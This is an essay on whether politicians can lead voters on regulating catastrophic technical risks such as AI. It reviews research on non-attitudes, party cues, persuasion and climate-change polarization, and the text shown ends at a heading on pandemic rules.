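# Can Elected Officials Lead Public Opinion on Regulating Technical Catastrophic Risks?

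## What it means to lead public opinion, and how to tell

Leading public opinion means taking a position that most voters do not yet hold and persuading them to adopt it. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether elected officials should do this. They distinguish between a delegate, who votes as constituents wish, and a trustee, who uses independent judgment on their behalf. The eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke defended the trustee role.

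The choice is especially hard in catastrophic-risk regulation, which means rules to prevent a rare, very large harm whose causes only specialists understand well. Older examples are fallout from nuclear tests, reactor accidents, engineered pathogens and the loss of the ozone layer. The newest is advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most American voters tell pollsters that they favour regulating it, but Congress and the president have held back.

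An official who sees a danger that voters have not noticed has no instructions from them to follow. The official can act as a trustee, using their own judgment, or leave the matter alone. If the official acts, voters may follow, take no interest, or punish the official for the costs they can see, since they give little credit for preventing a disaster. Which response is usual matters because, if officials can regulate only after the public demands it, the rules for many such risks will come after the first disaster.

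### Direction, strength and salience

Most polls measure the direction of opinion, which is the side people take. Strength is how firmly they hold that opinion. In *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, Luttrell, Petty and Briñol examine two features that bear on strength, namely how certain people are and how much merit they see on both sides. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A chemist may be certain that a solvent is dangerous but not consider it when voting.

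Researchers usually measure salience with an open question from the polling organisation Gallup, which asks respondents to name the most important problem facing the country. This is a demanding measure, because a danger can worry most people when an interviewer raises it even though almost nobody names it unprompted.

The difference matters to a legislator. Suppose a bill would make chemical plants keep their chlorine in several small tanks instead of one large one, so that a single leak could not poison a town. An interviewer explains the bill to 1,000 voters, and 800 favour it. Five of the 800 care enough to vote against a legislator who opposes the bill. The 200 opponents include 25 people who work at the local plant, fear for their jobs, and would vote against a legislator who supports the bill. The legislator would therefore lose 20 more votes by supporting the bill than by opposing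 it, even though 80% of the voters favour it.

Political scientists have noticed the same effect in larger settings. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, describe a voter who judges nearly every political outcome by its abortion policy and cares little about defence. This voter tends to have more influence over abortion policy than over defence policy, even though every vote counts equally.

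An official who sets out to lead may therefore succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) reconsidered his own influential theory that opinion flows mainly from political leaders to the public. He accepted strong evidence from the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that party supporters adopt the positions of their presidents and candidates. But Lenz also found that supporters give those positions little weight when they vote. A leader can thus change the direction of opinion without raising its salience. That may be enough to pass a law but not to protect its sponsors from a determined industry.

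### Non-attitudes and latent opinion

Polls can make the direction of public opinion look firmer than it is. Around 1980 George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked respondents whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. A third of them gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice of a magazine story about polling. When interviewers first offered the choice of having no opinion, the share fell to about one in ten. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a later British study, also found a significant minority willing to judge imaginary policies, and people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to do so.

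Political scientists call answers of this kind non-attitudes, an idea that goes back to Philip Converse. In a 1964 essay, he examined a survey that had asked the same Americans the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65 percent of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had answered at random.

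That figure could arise even if only 30% of respondents had fixed opinions. Suppose a share *s* have fixed opinions and everyone else picks one of two sides at random each time. The share who give the same answer twice is then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which equals 0.65 when *s* = 0.30.

Converse had another reason to suspect random answers. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their first answers would have predicted their third answers less well than their second answers did, but both predicted them equally well. This pattern fit a population of two groups, one whose answers never changed and one that answered at random. The fit was almost perfect on the question of whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power, on which Converse estimated that under a fifth of the electorate had real opinions. *An Extension and Test of Converse's “Black-and-White”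 Model of Response Stability* (Hill, 2001) later allowed for people who change their minds for good reasons.

Others attribute unstable answers to vague questions, which a person with a steady view may still answer differently on different days. Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion*, trace this argument to the political scientist Christopher Achen. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, an analysis of panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, combined answers to many questions to separate opinion from this kind of error, and found preferences surprisingly stable in all three periods. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, reached a conclusion closer to Converse's. They found that people hold stable views mainly when they know which positions go together ideologically and agree with their own party, and that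 on many issues only 20% to 40% of Americans do hold stable views.

For catastrophic risks, the more pessimistic reading seems safer. Parties often have no settled position on a new technical subject, so voters lack the knowledge of party positions that makes their answers more stable on other subjects. Officials also can't infer voters' views on reactors from their views on taxes, because ordinary voters' opinions on different subjects are only weakly related, far less so than those of political elites (Coppock and Green 2022). Agerberg and Christensen, in *Beyond Black and White*, attribute unstable answers to people's uncertainty about what they think, which is reasonable when they have never had cause to consider the subject.

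Public opinion as a whole can still be steadier than the opinions of individuals, because random errors in opposite directions cancel. Page and Shapiro checked 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had repeated, and on 58% of them the national result changed by less than six percentage points, roughly the smallest change that sampling error could not explain. Druckman and Leeper argue that whether opinion looks stable depends largely on whether researchers study individuals or totals. But this cancelling helps only if people have some real opinion underneath the errors and the errors are independent. A question that mentions only the benefits of a rule shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so if support for a technical rule stays at 80%, the reason may be that pollsters kept wording the question the same way.

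V. O. Key, a Harvard political scientist writing in the same period as Converse, defined public opinion as the private opinions that "governments find it prudent to heed" (quoted in Hacker 1962, a review of Key's book *Public Opinion and American Democracy*). This definition includes opinions that nobody has yet expressed, which Key called latent. He gave the example of a neighbourhood where people dislike burglary but do nothing about it until a wave of break-ins starts a movement to remove the chief of police.

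A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. A latent opinion is a view that most people hold, or would form if asked, but that does not yet affect their vote. A voter may make up a view about pressure valves when interviewed, yet also hold a firm but unspoken view about officials who let a plant explode. Experienced politicians worry about latent opinions. Zaller's example is John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show that voters were so committed, but Kennedy acted as though they were. Zaller thinks Kennedy may well have been right.

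### Three orders of events

In the familiar account of democracy, voters demand a rule, officials notice, and a law follows. In its review of the research, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2013) names elections as the most convincing reason for officials to behave this way, since those who stray far from voters' opinions risk losing their seats. Public demand for regulating a technical danger may begin with a focusing event, a sudden, visible accident or discovery that pushes the issue onto the public agenda.

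Leadership can also come before public agreement, as when a president takes up a danger, voters come to agree, and the legislature then acts. Voters may come to agree through persuasion, in which reasons or information change their opinion, or through elite cues, which are signals, such as a politician's stated position, that voters use instead of studying an issue themselves. AAPOR cites Franklin Roosevelt's efforts to educate an isolationist public about Nazi Germany, and adds that even then Roosevelt followed the polls and reacted to them.

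Officials can also pass a law before the public supports it, and public support may follow. Michael Bloomberg, as mayor of New York, held that leaders should decide on their own convictions and then convince the public. Sometimes officials legislate under quiet politics, when few voters are following the issue and organised interests and experts have the most influence. There may then be no public opinion worth measuring until the law is in force.

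Good polls taken at the right dates can distinguish these sequences. If public demand came first, polls should show a majority that cares about the issue before officials commit themselves. If an official led, support should rise between the official's first statement and the vote. If the law came first, polls taken before it passed should show indifference, non-attitudes or opposition. Actual cases are usually less clear-cut. Voters may have favoured a rule for years without thinking about it, until an official makes the issue prominent and passes something stricter than anyone had asked for. That official has followed the public on direction, led it on salience, and acted alone on the details.

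### The problem of cause

Knowing whether opinion or policy changed first only partly settles which led the other. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983), the best-known evidence that the two move together, compared American polls from 1935 to 1979 with changes in government policy. According to AAPOR, policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 66% of well over 200 cases, measured within a year after opinion had changed. They matched more often when the change in opinion was large or the issue was salient. Another political scientist, Alan Monroe, had examined whether policy agreed with the majority, and found that it did in 64% of cases. His later figures were 55% in the early 1990s and 53% by the end of that decade.

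Chance would produce 50%, so the earlier figures show a real but weak connection and the later ones almost none. The connection was also weakest on low-salience issues, which include most technical risks. Page and Shapiro concluded from the order of events that opinion had affected policy more than the reverse, but they warned against believing that American government is responsive throughout.

Even when the order of events is clear, something else may have changed both the official's position and public opinion. Suppose a reactor leaks in March, a governor calls for new rules in April, and in May a poll finds support for those rules up by twenty points. Anyone who compares polls from before and after the speech will attribute the leak's effect to the speech. The influence of organised groups and wealthy citizens can be misread in the same way. AAPOR notes recent research suggesting that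 they may have much of the actual influence on policy, and that policy matches wider opinion largely because the public happens to agree with them.

Anticipation is harder still to detect. An official who acts now on a guess about what voters will want next year is following the public, even though the official's act comes first in the record. Rottinghaus (2009), in *Expanding the Measure of Congruency*, tried to measure how often presidents guess well. He took a random sample of statements by presidents from Eisenhower to Clinton and kept 230 on policies for which he could find no poll in the year before the statement but at least one in the year after. Most presidents had majority support about 75% of the time. On October 10, 1963, for instance, Kennedy proposed selling surplus grain to the Soviet Union, and six days later 59% of those polled agreed.

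Kennedy may have sensed a view the public already held, or created it by speaking. Rottinghaus acknowledges that the data cannot show which happened, and that pollsters may have asked about a policy only because a president had raised it. Zaller argues more generally that if leaders choose positions they expect the public to like, they do not cause all of the agreement that follows, and studies that ignore this will overstate leaders' influence.

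Researchers have three main ways to get better evidence of whether leaders cause changes in opinion. The first is the panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, as Converse's did. It can show whether voters adopted a position after learning that their party's leader held it, or already held the position and chose the leader to match. Polls that use new respondents each time cannot show this. But a panel does not remove the effect of events that reach everyone at once, and people who answer at random will look like people who have changed their minds.

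In a survey experiment, the researcher gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. Jonathan Jones, writing in *The Spectator*, described one in which the polling company YouGov asked a British sample about Bishop's imaginary Act. One group heard only the question about repeal, another was first told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, and another that some Labour politicians did. Because the groups are random, any difference between their answers beyond sampling error must come from the party label. The method's weakness is that everyone hears the message, whereas in politics most people miss most messages. Participants also hear it only once, with no opponent replying, and the researcher usually records their answers within minutes.

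Field experiments randomly assign real contact with a politician, rather than what people read in a questionnaire. A legislator might invite randomly chosen constituents to a meeting, and independent researchers could survey both the invited and the uninvited weeks later. The comparison measures the effect of the contact, including the effect of invitations that people ignore. This method works for letters and meetings, but it needs a politician who will let the recipients be chosen at random. Researchers cannot randomly assign a treaty or a national law, so they depend on well-dated polls and on archives, where a president's private polling can show what the White House believed about the public when it made its decision. If a memorandum shows that advisers expected opposition and the president went ahead anyway, it is evidence of leadership that a published poll cannot supply.

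## How voters take positions from politicians they trust

Several researchers have used panel surveys and field experiments to test whether leaders move opinion. Much of their work starts from Zaller's theory, published in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), that opinion flows mainly from political leaders to the public. Zaller divided this process into steps, and a warning about a technical danger can fail at any of them.

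### Receiving, accepting and sampling

A voter first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and taking it in. People who follow politics closely receive far more messages than people who don't. When a governor warns that a chemical plant is unsafe, a regular newspaper reader is more likely to hear about it than a neighbour who watches only football.

The voter then accepts or rejects the message. Zaller assumed that people reject messages that conflict with their values or party loyalties, but only when they know enough to notice the conflict. Someone who doesn't know which party the governor belongs to has no partisan reason to doubt the warning. Inattentive people therefore believe most of the few messages they hear. Attentive people hear nearly all the messages but have more grounds to object, partly because they remember many earlier ones on the subject.

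When people accept a message, they retain what Zaller called a consideration, a reason that inclines them to one side of an issue. Most people hold considerations on both sides. When a pollster asks them a question, they answer according to the balance of whatever considerations come to mind, most often recent ones, rather than reporting a finished opinion.

The unstable answers that Converse took for guesses could also come from voters sampling among the considerations they hold. Suppose a voter holds four considerations about reactor rules, three in favour and one against, and one comes to mind at random in each interview. The voter will favour the rules with probability 0.75, and will give the same answer in two interviews with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. That is close to the 65 percent Converse saw, yet this voter has a real reason for every answer. If a senator's speech adds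 another consideration in favour, the probability of a favourable answer rises from 0.75 to 0.8. Across many such voters, support in the polls would rise by five percentage points, although nobody had exchanged one settled view for another.

Without the sampling step, the model reduces to a product of two probabilities:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept | received)

The last term is the chance that a voter who receives the message accepts it. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

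| Attention to politics | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting, once received | Chance of changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

Voters who pay moderate attention to politics change their views most, because they follow it closely enough to hear the message but know too little to find many objections. Nearly all inattentive voters would agree with the message, but four in five never hear it. Attentive voters nearly all hear it, and most of them reject it.

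Which voters change their opinions most depends on how widely the message is heard. If television repeated the same warning every night, the chances of receiving it might rise to 0.8, 0.9 and 1 for the three groups, from least to most attentive. Multiplying these by each group's chance of accepting a message it receives (0.9, 0.7 and 0.3) gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.30, so the least attentive voters would move most.

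The formula treats persuasion and elite cues alike, but the difference matters in practice for an official. Persuasion requires voters to listen to a whole argument, whereas a cue only requires them to learn who supports the policy.

### Letters from state legislators

Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, separated the two by working with eight Democratic state legislators in a Midwestern state. The researchers first surveyed voters in each district on four issues where the legislator's position was likely to be unpopular. The legislators then sent randomly assigned letters on official stationery to constituents who did not already share their position on the issue. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers telephoned the same people for what looked like an unrelated survey.

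A first trial in 2013 involved one legislator. About half of 1,146 voters got a letter stating his positions and the rest got nothing. Interviewers later reached 395 of the 1,146 again. Recipients were 6.5 percentage points more likely than the others to agree with him on the issue. Voters who had opposed his positions did not seem to resent the letter. Among them, recipients were 13.5 percentage points more likely to say they approved of him, though their gain on a five-point approval scale was small enough to be due to chance.

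People may simply like hearing from their legislator, so in the second trial, in 2014, seven other legislators sent every participant one of three letters. The control letter described the legislator's background, local achievements and services to constituents. The short policy letter added a position, with little more than an assertion that it would do good. The long policy letter gave a full argument for the position. One legislator who wanted a state pension plan for private workers wrote in the short letter that it would help many residents and their families. In the long letter, the legislator described the success of the existing fund for government workers and pointed out that fewer than half of Americans had any retirement assets.

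The researchers detected no effect from the extra argument in the long letters. They collected 2,528 answers from more than a thousand voters on 17 issues, scoring each answer 0 for disagreeing with the legislator, 0.5 for being undecided and 1 for agreeing. The short letters raised the average score by 0.039. The long letters raised it by 0.022, but that increase and the difference between the two effects could both be due to chance. The clearest change was that the short letters cut the share of answers opposing the legislator by about seven percentage points.

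The legislators again lost no measurable approval. Among 743 people who had opposed their legislator on at least one issue, those who got a letter stating a position they had opposed rated the legislator about as highly as those who got the control letter. The data rule out an average loss of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The legislators were surprised at how much they had moved opinion. Broockman and Butler suggest that legislators may overestimate how firm most people's views are because the constituents who contact them are unusually engaged.

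The average shift of 0.039 is small, but few people had absorbed the message. Those who got a short letter were only about 11 percentage points more likely than others to identify the legislator's position correctly. If those 11 in 100 account for the whole effect, each moved by about 0.36 on average (0.039 ÷ 0.108), or more than two-thirds of the way from disagreeing to being undecided. This estimate is rough because some people may have absorbed the position and forgotten where it came from. It suggests that reception, in Zaller's formula, was low and acceptance was fairly high.

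The experiment is a better test of position-taking than of argument. Even the short letters gave some kind of reason, and Broockman and Butler acknowledge that people may not have wanted to read the longer text. No opponent replied, and interviewers re-interviewed only about two-fifths of the second trial's participants. Many voters also already knew the topics, such as the minimum wage, school vouchers and marijuana.

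### When party leaders take or change a position

State legislators are minor figures, and only a fifth of the control group in the second trial had heard of their own legislator. Party leaders reach many more people, but the evidence about them comes mainly from panel studies and survey experiments.

When a campaign makes an issue prominent, voters' views on it come to match their choice of candidate more closely. Earlier researchers inferred that voters were starting to judge the candidates by the issue, an effect they called priming. Lenz corrected this account in a 2009 article, *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, by re-examining four such cases with panel data.

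One case was the 2000 American presidential election, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. If voters had begun to judge the candidates by this proposal, people who already disliked the idea should have turned away from Bush. Across the four cases, Lenz found little evidence of such shifts. Instead, some people learned from the campaign where the candidates stood, and then often adopted the position of the one they already preferred.

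Panel data cannot show why voters adopt a politician's position. Broockman and Butler give the example of Alan Abramowitz's 1978 study of the debates between Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, in which viewers tended to take up their favoured candidate's position on unemployment insurance. The panel data would look the same whether Democrats deferred to Carter's judgment or he convinced them with arguments that appealed to values Democrats share.

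Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, separated loyalty from principle by using the fact that Donald Trump had made both conservative and liberal statements about policy. A survey could therefore truthfully attribute either kind to him. Many Republicans moved in whichever direction Trump had taken, even though conservative principles would have led them to resist his liberal positions. This was most common among strong Republicans, Trump supporters, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. According to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope also found that Barack Obama's positions influenced Democrats, though the evidence was stronger for Trump.

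Zaller's formula helps explain why people who knew little followed so readily. Everyone in a survey receives the cue, so the groups differ only in how readily they accept it. The conservatives' response is harder to explain, because people who check messages against their principles should have rejected a liberal proposal, whoever made it. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty is the stronger motive, and doubt that many of these people are conservatives in more than name.

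The largest effect in this group of studies comes from Denmark. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), Slothuus and Bisgaard interviewed the same group of Danes five times in 2010 and 2011, hoping that some party would reverse its position on welfare. Major parties, including the prime minister's, did so twice, first by proposing a 50 percent cut to a widely used unemployment insurance programme and later by proposing to abolish a popular early retirement scheme. The interviews before and after one of these reversals were less than two months apart, which left little time for other events to influence their answers.

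The researchers compared supporters of the parties that switched with similar people whose parties had not. Opinion among the supporters moved about 15 percentage points towards the new position, and some of them went from opposing the cuts to supporting them. *Party over Pocketbook?* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) examined a dispute over the pay and work rights of Danish public employees and found that even people who stood to lose money followed their party.

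The American letters probably had smaller effects than the 15 points in Denmark partly because voters were less likely to get the message. A prime minister's party turning against a popular pension scheme is front-page news, whereas many people throw away a legislator's letter. The Danish figure also covers only the parties' own supporters, while the letters went to constituents of every political leaning. Parties that reverse themselves also normally explain why, so the Danish effect may include some persuasion.

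Supporters of the same party can also differ in how readily they follow it. Finland's government made a popular decision to extend compulsory education and an unpopular one to close a route to early retirement for older laid-off workers. In *Putting partisan influence into political context*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa followed opinion on both reforms and found that committed party voters responded differently from less committed ones.

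### What voters do with information and arguments

In most of these cases, people knew little about the policy beyond who supported it. The political scientist John Bullock tested what happens when people know more. In two experiments, which he reported in 2011, he had participants read about a health-care policy and varied both what it would do and which party backed it. He found that people rarely have even a little information about policies, but that when they do, it affects their attitudes at least as much as party cues do. The cues also did not stop people from thinking about the policy.

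Later experiments support him. In one, described by LSE (2019), Democrats would follow their party to either side of a choice between a sales tax and an income tax, but they became less willing to do so once the researchers told them that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the effect of party cues, while asking people to think harder did not by itself.

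In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether an argument still persuades people who learn that their own party leader disagrees with it. Many theorists have held that learning the leader's position activates people's loyalty and closes their minds to contrary evidence. In September 2021 the researchers surveyed more than 5,000 Americans, all either Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. Each gave an opinion on five of 24 policies. Before answering, some learned their leader's position, some read an argument against that position, some saw both, and some saw neither.

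One policy was whether the military should be able to waterboard suspected terrorists. Trump had endorsed such techniques, and the argument against them cited a 2014 Senate report which found that they rarely produced reliable intelligence. Tappin and Rand write in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, that they had expected Trump's endorsement to weaken the argument's effect, but it did not. People moved towards their leader's position when they learned it and towards the argument when they read it, and the argument moved them about as far whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly repeated the analysis with additional checks in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and the result held.

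An argument against a policy can have its full effect on voters and still be outweighed by a leader's endorsement. Suppose that the endorsement raises support among party supporters by eight points and the argument lowers support by five. Supporters who encounter both will end up three points more favourable than they began, whereas the endorsement alone would have moved them by eight.

The legislators' letters seem to contradict this finding, because the longer arguments in them added nothing. The most likely explanation is that people taking a survey usually read the paragraph in front of them, whereas people opening their post may only glance at a letter. The arguments in the letters also supported a position the legislator had already stated, so they may have had little further effect, while those in the survey gave people a reason to disagree with their leader.

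An official who disagrees with their party's leader about a technical danger can therefore still shift opinion somewhat among the party's supporters. The difficulty is getting supporters to listen, and in politics the leader's allies also keep repeating the leader's reasons.

### How long the effects last

A change in opinion that lasts a week may help an official win a vote in the legislature but will not protect a law for years. Broockman and Butler measured the effect of their letters after about a week, so it lasted at least that long. Slothuus and Bisgaard describe the Danish shift as durable. But the Danish parties stood by their new positions, so supporters could hear them many times, and the effect of a single message might have faded.

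Tappin and Luke Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, cite research on arguments in newspaper opinion articles, in which about half of the initial change in attitudes remained up to a month later. They suggest that the effect of a cue may fade sooner because, according to several theories, people use cues as a shortcut without thinking them through, and so may have less to remember afterwards. If so, a cue could change attitudes more than an argument on the first day but less a month later. An official who relies on cues would then have to keep repeating the position, or have a whole party do so.

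### Cues about unfamiliar technical dangers

These findings suggest that politicians might have unusually strong influence on voters' views about catastrophic risks, because voters have few earlier views to defend and cannot easily judge the danger themselves. But that influence might instead be unusually weak, because few voters will hear what a politician thinks about reactor valves or laboratory filters.

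In terms of the formula, acceptance may be high while reception is very low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three equal groups of voters, who pay low, middle and high attention to politics, would accept a warning about an obscure danger with probabilities 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7 if they received it, but that their chances of receiving it are only 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. About 15% of all voters will change their minds, most of them people who follow politics closely. If a president takes up the warning and the chances of receiving it rise to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, the figure rises to 63%, even though the message and voters' willingness to accept it have not changed.

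Some research supports the idea that people readily accept cues on such subjects. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of views on legal immigration, cites a 2002 review by Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa, who concluded that cues tend to work better when an issue is complex or people know little about politics. The researchers who ran the tax experiment likewise say that citizens are most open to elite influence on unfamiliar policies. Few voters consider technical risks important, and *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, which draws on two rounds of interviews with the same people, reports that cues move people less on issues they do consider important.

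A 2025 experiment on solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, gives a more direct measure. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, respondents trusted a messenger from their own party more than one from the other party, by 1.03 points among Republicans and 1.26 among Democrats on a scale from 0 to 10. The messenger's party made much less difference to support for the technology, which was 0.37 points higher among Republicans and 0.41 higher among Democrats when the messenger came from their own party. These figures may still overstate what an endorsement adds, because the comparison is with a messenger from the opposing party, and some people may have reacted against that messenger.

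On a technical question, the speaker's party can also determine whether people believe the facts. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports an experiment in which some participants received false information about a new vaccine and then a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The correction made the vaccine seem less harmful only when it came from the participant's own party. This limits how far the more hopeful findings about information apply to catastrophic risks. Most people can see why a sales tax costs the poor a larger share of their income, but they can't check a statement about a vaccine's side effects in the same way, so they have to decide whether to trust the person making it.

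There is stronger evidence that few people take in the cues. The legislators' letters were addressed to voters by name, yet raised knowledge of the legislator's position by only 11 to 14 percentage points. News coverage seems to do little better. In *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, Skytte (2025) examined the kind of cues found in everyday reporting and found that most people barely changed their views on policy. A news story may mention a party's position only in passing.

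Low reception therefore looks like the larger obstacle, although the case for high acceptance is also weaker than theory suggests. The biggest shift came on Danish welfare, where people had views and money at stake but could hardly avoid hearing what their party had done. Opinion on geoengineering moved by less than half a point out of ten, even though the subject was unfamiliar and the survey showed everyone the message. The two studies measure opinion differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that voters will adopt whatever position a politician takes on a subject they have never considered.

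### Politicians' names and AI policy

AI would be a good subject for testing these predictions, but no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly attached politicians' names to AI policies. The existing evidence is indirect. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey in Germany and the United States, found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour four kinds of AI moderation, including measures for safety and against bias. These differences match what politicians in those parties say. Voters may have taken their views from the politicians, or chosen their party because of values that also make them favour moderation.

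Toscano and Stone (2026) came closer in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, which polled American voters on quotations about AI from Republican senator Josh Hawley, White House adviser David Sacks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen and Pope Leo. But because each speaker said something different, the poll cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the words. YouGov's experiment on the imaginary Public Affairs Act avoided this problem by changing only the party label.

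*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an online experiment scheduled for August to November 2026, varies which identities, economic or other, participants are asked to reflect on. Participants then divide $100 among organisations that deal with different consequences of AI.

Broockman and Butler's method would suit this question. Legislators considering an AI safety bill could send randomly chosen constituents one of three letters: one stating the legislator's position, one that also explained the danger, and one that did not mention AI. Interviewers could then call after a week and again after six months. If the letter with the explanation persuaded more people than the one without it, especially after six months, officials would have evidence that explaining a technical danger to voters is worth the effort.

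## When a politician's support divides the public

The state legislators lost no measurable approval when they wrote to constituents who disagreed with them, perhaps because most recipients had never heard of the sender. But nearly everyone knows who the president is, and many voters' dislike of the president can turn them against a policy they might otherwise have accepted.

Suppose 60% of each party's supporters favour a rule on chemical storage. A famous senator endorses it, and support rises to 68% in the senator's party but falls to 50% in the other. If the parties are equal in size, overall support barely changes, from 60% to 59%. But the two parties' supporters are now 18 points apart, and legislators in the other party have less reason to vote for the rule. Political scientists call this divergence partisan polarization.

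### Cues from the opposing party's leader

Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, tested this during the 2008 presidential campaign. He asked Americans about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, choosing policies that both Barack Obama and John McCain supported. One randomly chosen group read only a description of the policy. Another group also learned that Obama supported it, and a third that McCain did. Because one group saw no name, he could separate attraction from repulsion, which the geoengineering experiment could not do.

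In a summary for the *American Journal of Political Science* (2014), Nicholson reported that endorsements from the candidates Barack Obama and John McCain did not raise support for a policy within their own parties. But Democrats became more likely to oppose a policy when they learned that McCain backed it, and Republicans reacted the same way to Obama. In a further experiment, George W. Bush's endorsement increased opposition among Democrats without persuading Republicans. Party labels alone did not have this effect.

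Zaller's model does not fully explain this, because a voter who only rejects a message keeps the same opinion. To move the other way, the voter must treat the endorsement as a reason to oppose the policy. This can be sensible, since a Democrat who knows little about foreclosures may suspect that a plan McCain likes will not help the people Democrats care about. Nicholson puts more weight on group identity, meaning that people see politicians as on their own side or the other side, and distance themselves from those on the other side.

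The safest conclusion is that a famous rival's support can repel voters, especially during a campaign, but does not always do so. Hertz (2021), a small study published on a personal website, repeated an earlier experiment on the minimum wage. Each extra dollar a leader proposed raised the minimum wage people wanted by 22 cents, whether the leader was from their own party or the opposing one. People with no figure in mind may have used the leader's as a starting point. The study's two other experiments, on security spending and infrastructure, found no clear effect. Nicholson's other result, that leaders fail to persuade their own side, also conflicts with the studies of Trump and of the Danish parties.

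### How climate change became a party issue

In the mid-1990s, Republicans and Democrats differed little over whether the planet was warming. An early sign of division came in late 1997, when Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty on greenhouse gases. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans before and after that debate and found that opinion as a whole hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart.

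The gap between the parties kept growing. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared the environment with nearly a dozen other subjects in Gallup's surveys, including health care and illegal immigration, and found that none divided the parties more. Guber also grouped people by how well they said they understood global warming. The parties' supporters differed only among people who had learned about the issue and become familiar with what politicians said about it. If these people had mainly learned the science, the best-informed supporters of the two parties should have been closer together.

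Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether political news leads American conservatives to doubt climate change by comparing their views on climate change and evolution. Many doubt both, although scientists agree on both. Conservatives who consumed more political news were much more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution. Tesler also found that opinion on global warming varied across periods and countries with the amount of ideological rhetoric people heard.

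Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, concluded that Democratic politicians had influenced climate scepticism more than Republican politicians had. They combined nearly 200 polls to measure scepticism for each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and each year from 1986 to 2014. They then used software to measure news coverage over the same periods, including politicians' messages. Changes in scepticism were associated with messages from politicians, especially Democrats, and this was true among Republican voters too. On this account, Republican voters repeatedly heard Democrats call for action and came to regard climate change as the other party's cause.

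The quarterly series has at most 56 points, and many things changed together over those years. For example, Democrats talk most about climate when they are proposing laws, which is also when opponents of those laws are most active. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment, showing party cues to 3,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They report that the results support a causal effect, though the experiment has the usual limits of a survey experiment.

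The gap between the parties can also widen when supporters of both move in the same direction. *Climate Change in the American Mind* reports polling by Pew in which the share of Democrats who called climate change a top government priority rose by 27 percentage points between 2010 and 2018, while the share of Republicans who did so rose by 7. The gap between them grew by 20 points.

### Industry and conservative groups

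Many researchers instead blame an organised campaign to create doubt. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Conway describe how a few scientists with ties to industry and conservative think tanks disputed the evidence on tobacco and later on global warming. In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), Farrell analysed some 40,000 texts from 164 organisations opposed to climate action, and found that organisations with corporate funding were more likely to have produced texts meant to divide opinion.

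This is good evidence that the campaign existed, but it does not show how much of it reached voters. In an earlier article, *Party elites or manufactured doubt?* (2018), Merkley and Stecula examined thousands of news stories. They found that organised sceptics received little attention and that coverage became more partisan as the issue grew more prominent. That suggests most voters learned which side to take from politicians.

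Industry may still have caused the division indirectly. Its allies could have persuaded Republican politicians and commentators, who then passed the doubts on to voters. Tesler's result cannot show whether this happened, since politicians and think tanks both reach people through the news. The cause matters to a sponsor because Republican co-sponsors might have prevented much of the division if Republicans were reacting to Democratic messengers, whereas industry, if it was responsible, would have fought a costly rule whoever proposed it.

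### Who proposed the pandemic rules

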